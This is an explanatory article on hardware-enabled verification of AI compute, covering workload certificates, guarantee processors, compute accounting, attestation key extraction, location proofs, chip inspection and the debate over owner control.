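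In the memory test, the verifier first fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At random moments up to two minutes apart, it asks for a hash of the data with a fresh nonce. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that some of the data moved to the host's memory, and the delay exposed this. A smaller model that fits in the remaining space can go undetected, so the test only limits how much memory a hidden job can use.

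The study shows that the timings differ, but it does not set a threshold for any test or measure how often a test would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. An idle H100 can answer in place of a busy one, which is a bigger problem for anyone counting GPUs. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to recognize the GPU's model, but these differences do not identify the individual chip. A late answer also shows only that the GPU was busy, and permitted work can cause the same delay as forbidden work.

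### Certificates for whole jobs

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal for recording the workload itself. As described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the chip would take snapshots of its memory, including the model's weights, at random moments and securely store their hashes. At an audit, the developer would hand over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. The stored hashes would prevent the developer from inventing a different history later. But the auditor would see trade secrets, and skilled engineers would need a lot of time to check that a workload was not disguised.

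Baker and colleagues propose automating more of this with workload certificates. Trusted system software on the GPUs and main processors would sign a statement about each job:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data that move during the job. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in these exchanges.
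3. It checks whether the model meets the rules, such as a required result on a safety test. Alternatively, it signs a log so that inspectors can run the test later on hardware that keeps the model confidential.
4. It issues a certificate with the findings and the amount of computing time used.
5. Inspectors look for missing certificates by comparing them with other records of the chips' activity.

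The second step is the hardest. An operator could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output. It could also submit a "training" program that simply copies finished weights out of the training data, which would give the model a false history. As a defence, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors accept only training code of the form

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, ..., g_i)

Here W_i is the weights after i steps, each g is a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights, calculated from the data), and u is a short update rule. The inspectors' own software would connect these parts, so the operator's program could not write to the weights in any other way. A cheat would have to hide the copying in the code that calculates the model's error, so inspectors could concentrate on that code. Nobody has shown that this would catch every attempt to hide copying, and the RAND paper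 lists the problem as unsolved.

A dishonest operator could also run the forbidden part of a job on chips that issue no certificates. To prevent this, either the other chips would have to reject unattested chips, as in a cluster that protects secret weights, or the main processor would have to list every chip in the certificate.

Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues cite a limited open-source version from 2023, and Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of the code and data used to train a model. Such a record can show how one job ran, but the operator can still run another job without one. The automatic checks for disguised workloads exist only as a design.

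### A separate processor that observes the accelerator

Workload certificates rely on security features inside the AI chip, which has to be fast, complicated and secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checks to a small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The small processor could have a public design that rival countries could inspect. It would sign conclusions, for example that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

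The guarantee processor could read the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, counters or power use. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read, so the accelerator could not receive instructions or exchange results unseen. Replacing the network card would be an easier way to add an interlock to existing servers, but data that GPUs exchange inside a server would not pass through it.

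Seeing the instructions does not prove that the accelerator followed them. The guarantee processor could therefore repeat a small random share of the calculations and compare the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 multiprocessors, so repeating the work of one would take about 0.5 per cent of the GPU's computing power.

Petrie and Aarne also describe how interlocks could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips:

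1. Each accelerator restarts with empty memory, and its interlock starts a new count at zero.
2. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a list of every accelerator that could have influenced the data and each one's count.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs the list.

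Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If each chip instead kept a list with a separate entry for each accelerator, the list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000. For a million accelerators, each list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that such chips normally exchange.

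An operator could try to reset the count by stopping a job just below a legal limit, exporting the weights, and importing them as data for a new job. The interlock would therefore hash all data from outside and accept large amounts only if an auditor had inspected them or could confirm that the same hash existed some time earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months if the limit were 10^26 and the required delay were three months.

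Most of this system has not been built. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures power use at high resolution. They estimate that if a chip maker built the guarantee processor into its accelerators, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the maker began work. Adding the processor to existing servers could be faster, but the processor might then be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

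### Showing that nothing else ran

An operator can present 40 genuine certificates and withhold the forty-first. One defence is a signed counter. The chip records how many certificates it has started, in storage where the number can only go up, such as a row of fuses. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the signed count. If the count is 41 and the operator presents 40 certificates, one is missing. The chip has to increase the count when a job starts, because if it waited until the end, the operator could cut the power just before then and the job would not be counted.

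The counter misses any work that the chip does while the software that updates it is absent. An operator might install different firmware, run a secret job and then restore the approved version. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the firmware stayed in place:

- A firmware update could permanently remove the option to turn off secure boot.
- A counter in hardware could advance on every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware.
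- Inspectors could request attestation at random times and demand an answer faster than anyone could reinstall the firmware.
- Inspectors could give the chip a password at start-up that it keeps only in working memory. If the chip later returned the password, this would show that it had not lost power.

Attestation requests sent at random times work best against long jobs. If they arrive every six hours on average, the probability that none arrives during a job that needs different firmware for 24 hours is e^(−24/6), or about 2 per cent. For a one-hour job, it is about 85 per cent. The requests also need a network connection, which a highly secure data centre may not allow.

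Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other direction. Inspectors work out how much computing the chips could have done and ask the operator to account for it. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 GPUs and an inspection covers 720 hours, or 30 days:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (1,000 × 720) | 720,000 |
| Covered by certificates | 690,000 |
| Missing | 30,000 (4.2%) |

If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, the missing time could hide

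30,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.3 × 10^22 operations

This is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. It is far below the 10^26 operations in the example of a legal limit, but the same 4.2 per cent gap in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would amount to about 5 × 10^25 operations over twelve such months. A percentage that is acceptable for a small data centre could therefore be much too high for a large one.

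The gap may have an innocent cause, such as repairs or a lack of customers. Electricity meters on each server can help check this, because an idle GPU uses much less power than a busy one. If the meters showed that GPUs were idle for 25,000 of the missing hours, only 5,000 hours would remain unexplained, enough for about 7 × 10^21 operations.

The 690,000 certified hours also need checking. If trusted software on the chip measures the time, the operator has to distort the measurement to cheat, for instance by running the clock faster than the rated speed. If inspectors estimate the time from the declared work, their estimate depends on how efficiently the GPUs ran. Suppose the operator declares work that would take 690,000 hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, but its engineers secretly achieve 4.4 × 10^14. The work then takes about 627,000 hours and leaves about 63,000 for undeclared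 work, which is twice the visible gap.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways for inspectors to deal with this:

- They can assume that the operator works as efficiently as anyone has managed on similar jobs. An honest but less efficient operator would then seem to have hours missing, so inspectors might have to help it improve.
- They can estimate the number of operations from power use, as N = ∫ P(t) e(t) dt, where P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations per joule. A GPU that draws 700 watts and performs 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule would reach about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. But e changes with the type of calculation, the temperature and the clock speed. Training programs also often repeat calculations to save memory, so inspectors would have to limit how much repetition they accept.
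- They can compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. An operator might find a way to run the job on fewer GPUs while imitating its pattern, and Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether this is possible.

An operator can also overstate the work it declares. It might list the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that do not affect the result but skip them in the real run. Inspectors can search for near-duplicate jobs and require the operator to explain them. Useless calculations are harder to find because inspectors have to show that a simpler program would have produced the same model.

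## What remains when the chip's owner or maker is the adversary

An operator who can copy the attestation key out of a chip can sign any report or certificate they like, so they don't need to hide a job from the counters. A maker that kept a copy of the key could do the same. How far a verifier can still rely on a report depends on which party it distrusts.

| Case | Assumption that fails | Assumptions still needed |
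|---|---|---|
| A tenant distrusts the cloud's software | The host's operating system and management software are honest | Nobody tampers with the hardware, and the chip maker is honest |
| A regulator distrusts the company that holds the machine | Nobody tampers with the hardware | The chip maker is honest |
| A state distrusts the chip's designer as well | The chip maker is honest | The state's own inspections and calculations are sound |

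Chip makers designed attestation in confidential computing for the case where the chip's owner is the adversary, but it can fail even then. In 2026, researchers presented a software-only flaw that let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD processors and forge their attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. Makers can often fix such flaws with an update, but the weaknesses that physical attacks exploit are harder to fix.

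### An owner who can open the machine

In October 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because those GPUs rely on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

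Neither processor maker treated this as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no mitigations. But AMD sometimes goes further than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates for a different flaw that also needs physical access.

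The policy makes sense for a large cloud provider with guards and locked server rooms. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that the move to confidential virtual machines shifted the technology's use mainly to the cloud. Vendors could then exclude physical attackers from their threat models, and customers had to trust the physical security of the provider's building.

Many users understood the promise differently. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, counted more than a dozen organizations, besides the chip makers, whose assurances about this protection were confusing, misleading or false. He also found chip makers recommending it for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. Georgia Tech, where several of the researchers work, highlighted his criticism of "exaggerated promises". *Physical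 integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that researchers behind a related attack advised networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted machine. According to the post, every network that published a response either already had further admission checks or added them.

### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

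A normal processor report identifies the hardware and software but not the building. One remedy is for a cloud provider to vouch for its own machines. Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, works as follows:

1. A newly installed server generates an identifier, which stays the same until someone performs a factory reset.
2. The provider signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to it.
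3. The processor includes the identifier in its attestation reports.
4. The verifier checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the statement.

An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home has no such statement from a major cloud. But the verifier has to trust the provider's guards, staff and inventory. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Their format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider endorsed a server in June 2026 and an employee took it away in 2027, the endorsement could remain valid until June 2031. A factory reset would make the endorsement useless, but the thief has no reason to perform one. Providers can reduce the risk by choosing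 a shorter validity period.

Data Center Execution Assurance, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, also checks the host's software. It compares measurements from the virtual machine with those from the server's TPM, which the infrastructure owner vouches for. It limits the response time to expose a relay through a distant machine. Its users must trust the TPM and its supply chain as well as the provider. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that neither method detects whether an endorsed machine has been removed from the building.

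Both methods protect a verifier who trusts the provider and is worried about outsiders, but they don't help a regulator who suspects the provider, because the provider signs the evidence.

Export controls raise a different question about location, namely which country a chip is in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would let owners show that they had not passed chips to restricted buyers. Response times can set a limit on distance. A trusted server sends a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server measures the round-trip time t. No signal travels faster than light, at speed c, so the chip's distance d satisfies

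d ≤ c × t / 2

If the trusted server receives the answer 4 milliseconds after sending its challenge, the device that answered is at most 600 kilometres away. The true distance is smaller, because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum. The device may not be the chip, since an owner who had copied the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip worked in another country.

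### Lists, revocation and regular challenges

A verifier can also accept only processors on an approved list. This stops someone from buying a server, extracting its key and joining under a new identity. But somebody has to decide which processors belong on the list. One alliance sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a particular processor, so users have to trust the witnesses. The Ritual engineer doubts that checking processors one at a time can work on a large scale. A list also gives no protection if the owner of an approved processor extracts its key later.

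Revocation has to wait until someone notices that the key was stolen, and the verifier relies on whoever investigates the theft. Giving the same server a new key doesn't solve the problem if its owner can extract that one too.

Flashbots' *ZTEE* proposes regular challenges to detect some thefts earlier. Each chip would have to sign a random number every few minutes or hours and post the answer publicly. A chip taken offline for a long physical attack would miss its deadline. Network failures would cause missed answers too, and an attack that left the chip running would go unnoticed. The verifier would also have to trust the source of the random numbers to keep them unpredictable.

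### Stronger memory encryption and sealed enclosures

Encryption keeps the contents of memory secret, but it doesn't necessarily reveal that someone has changed them. Integrity protection adds a short authentication code to each piece of data so the processor can detect an altered value. Replay protection also detects when someone has restored an old value along with its old, valid code.

Intel (2025) says its standard memory encryption gives limited secrecy against physical attackers and neither of the other two protections. Some recent Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against certain attacks, but it can't stop an attacker who learns something by observing memory without changing it. The verifier has to trust the processor's encryption circuit and needs evidence that the owner turned the mode on. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers recommend software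 countermeasures, but that these are likely to be expensive.

A sealed enclosure protects more than the memory. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding one erases its keys when it detects an intrusion. IFP, a US policy institute, proposes combining a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor like the one Petrie and colleagues describe. Verifiers would then have to trust the enclosure's manufacturer and believe that the owner cannot open and reseal it.

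Tamper-evident seals also require inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest examining a random sample and using tamper-evident cameras between visits. The owner could have its staff accompany the inspectors to check that they don't steal secrets, as states do in nuclear arms control. A broken seal may reveal a treaty violation in time for other states to respond. It is much less useful to a company whose model weights were inside, because the thief may already have copied them.

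### A maker that holds every role

A sealed enclosure doesn't help if the chip inside it was dishonest from the start. With the H100, NVIDIA certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the default verification service. Each role would give a dishonest maker a different way to deceive a customer:

- With a copy of a chip's private key, it could sign a false report without touching the chip.
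- With its certificate authority, it could certify a key that belongs to no chip at all.
- With its firmware key, it could approve a harmful version for one customer and add that version's hash to the reference values.
- With its verification service, it could report success whatever the chip sent.

A second chip can expose some of these deceptions unless the maker also controls its keys, and a public log can expose some only if the verifier requires it.

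An honest maker may also face a government order. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root key material for their processors, and that a secret legal demand could force them to disclose it. The engineer calls this speculative, and adds that the government would also need the customer's encrypted data, for example from the cloud provider. A government with legal power over both the chip maker and the cloud provider could demand both the keys and the data.

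Distrust of a chip's designer has already caused a diplomatic dispute. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip sold in China. A signed report from the H20 could not have settled the dispute, because the suspect chip would have produced the report itself.

### Open designs

A state that could read the whole design would at least know what to look for, but a chip's design exists in several forms, and most are secret. Engineers write code that describes the chip's logic. Software turns the code into a netlist (a list of components and their connections), and other software turns the netlist into a layout, the layered image that the factory prints. Companies can publish the code and netlist if they own them, but the layout usually has to stay secret because it reveals details of the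 factory's process.

Flashbots says that the most advanced chipmaking process whose details are openly published has a nominal size of 130 nanometres, while the most advanced factories are at about 2 nanometres. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres can cost 20 times as much as making it with even an older 28-nanometre process, and its power and speed can be 5 to 10 times worse. An entirely open AI accelerator would therefore be far too slow to compete.

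A more realistic option is to open-source only the security block, as Caliptra does. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip really uses the block. Otherwise, a trustworthy block could be a decoy while other circuits did the work unseen.

### Opening and scanning the chips

An open design is only a claim about the silicon until someone compares the two. The RAND paper sets out a way to do this:

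1. Inspectors choose chips at random, remove their layers one by one and scan each layer with an electron microscope.
2. They compare the scans with the layout that the designer disclosed.
3. They reconstruct the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist.
4. They search the design itself for backdoors, because a chip can match a malicious design perfectly.
5. They read the first start-up code directly from the scanned ROM, because malicious firmware could lie about itself.

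Chip companies already use the first three techniques to investigate faults and patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the designer's code as an open research problem. Repeating the design process from the code is also difficult, because the software doesn't always give the same result twice and one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Scanning is also slow, because a chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres wide. Inspectors could save time by grinding 100 copies down to different layers and scanning them all at once, but this destroys more chips and needs more microscopes. They could also scan only the security block, which would leave most of the chip unexamined.

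Flashbots compares this with methods that leave the chip intact:

| Method | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Removing layers and scanning them | Every layer, including very subtle changes to the silicon | Destroys the chip |
| X-ray imaging | A detailed image of the whole chip | Needs a machine the size of a building |
| Infrared light through the back | Which areas contain no transistors | Misses small changes and the wiring |

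Infrared inspection is cheap enough to use on large numbers of chips, but it requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some of the coatings and meshes that protect against a dishonest owner. Destructive inspection leaves the chip unusable, and its images are hard to tie to a particular chip afterwards, so a dishonest inspector could frame an honest manufacturer.

Flashbots would reduce the risk of collusion by assigning chips to inspectors at random, sending some to a second inspector, and then assigning the approved chips to buyers at random. This would prevent a manufacturer from directing an altered chip to a chosen victim or a friendly inspector. The scheme works only if inspection doesn't destroy the chips.

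No scan can show whether the maker kept a copy of the chip's key, so the chip should generate its key after inspection or when it reaches its owner. Rivals would also need a way to revoke the designer's authority to sign firmware updates.

NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) considers hidden circuits more likely in the early stages of design and manufacture, so checks there matter most. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique is sufficient. It proposes that neutral organizations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. Governments have started to write such requirements for their own suppliers. According to Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips, the US National Security Agency published the first of three planned levels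 of assurance for custom chips in August 2026.

Whistleblowers could also reveal a backdoor that inspectors had missed. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because the change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. However, a government that controlled the whole company could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group.

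### Cost, and hardware that both rivals accept

In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues doubt that rival states can rely on the security features of current AI chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can't repair a flaw in the silicon of a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs of all kinds in 2023 alone. Baker and colleagues still allow that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, or that states could start with other methods and replace the chips over a longer period.

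Separate devices, such as power meters and network taps, would be easier to trust. Rivals could jointly watch them being made and take apart a random sample. The inspected state could keep the devices off the internet so the other side could not use them to spy or sabotage. But precise checks might need one device per AI chip, or millions in total. Because the devices would measure each chip only from outside, they could also miss a small amount of forbidden work.

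Some methods don't need any computer that both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the work in advance and repeating random samples of it on several kinds of hardware. To go undetected, a backdoor in one supplier's chips would have to produce the same false answer as independent chips from another supplier. When the code runs only on the suspect's chips, inspectors could emulate those chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

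Using several suppliers makes results more reliable but secrets less safe. When three parties repeat a calculation, one honest party is enough to expose a false answer, but if all three hold the model's weights, any one of them can leak them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a small shared cluster in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state controls the room, the outgoing data and what people carry out. This lets each state guard against its main concern, false results for the inspecting state and leaks for the inspected state, but it requires building and staffing a special facility.

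### The objection that the machine no longer obeys its owner

Every defence against a dishonest owner also takes some control away from an honest one. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, raised this objection in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He called the technology "treacherous computing" because the computer contains keys that its owner cannot use freely and that other people can rely on to decide what the owner may run. For example, a service could refuse anyone who had modified their operating system, even if only to remove advertising or fix a bug.

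One reply is that attestation is voluntary. A cloud company offers it because customers will pay for proof that the company can't read their data. The argument is convincing for rented GPUs, where the owner profits from giving up some control. It is weaker if every bank or employer demands a report, since people can then refuse only by going without the service.

Another reply is to let owners control the keys, as Caliptra does when it lets owners certify their own chips. This protects the owner's independence, but an outsider who distrusts the owner has no reason to accept the owner's certificate. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further and proposed an "owner override" that would let a computer's owner make it sign any report the owner chose, true or false. This would completely answer Stallman's objection, but any design that gives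 the owner this power makes the reports worthless to a regulator or tenant who distrusts the owner.

The remaining reply is to limit who must attest and for what purpose. Baker and colleagues consider only rules for work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for months, which would exempt personal computers and small clusters. They also separate reporting from enforcement. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of security blocks in each chip, each able to stop the chip from working without up-to-date authorization. Whoever issued the authorizations could also shut down an honest owner's chips. The RAND paper suggests a milder arrangement, in which the inspected state's own chips grant the licences and the other side can see every request but cannot refuse it. If states want the power to refuse, they could require several parties to agree before it is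 used.

Broad controls may also drive buyers away. CSIS expects governments and companies that worry about US oversight to look for other suppliers, which would leave fewer chips under any American scheme. A narrow rule reduces that incentive, but its limits depend on law and politics, because a later government could use the attestation built for a treaty to demand much more.
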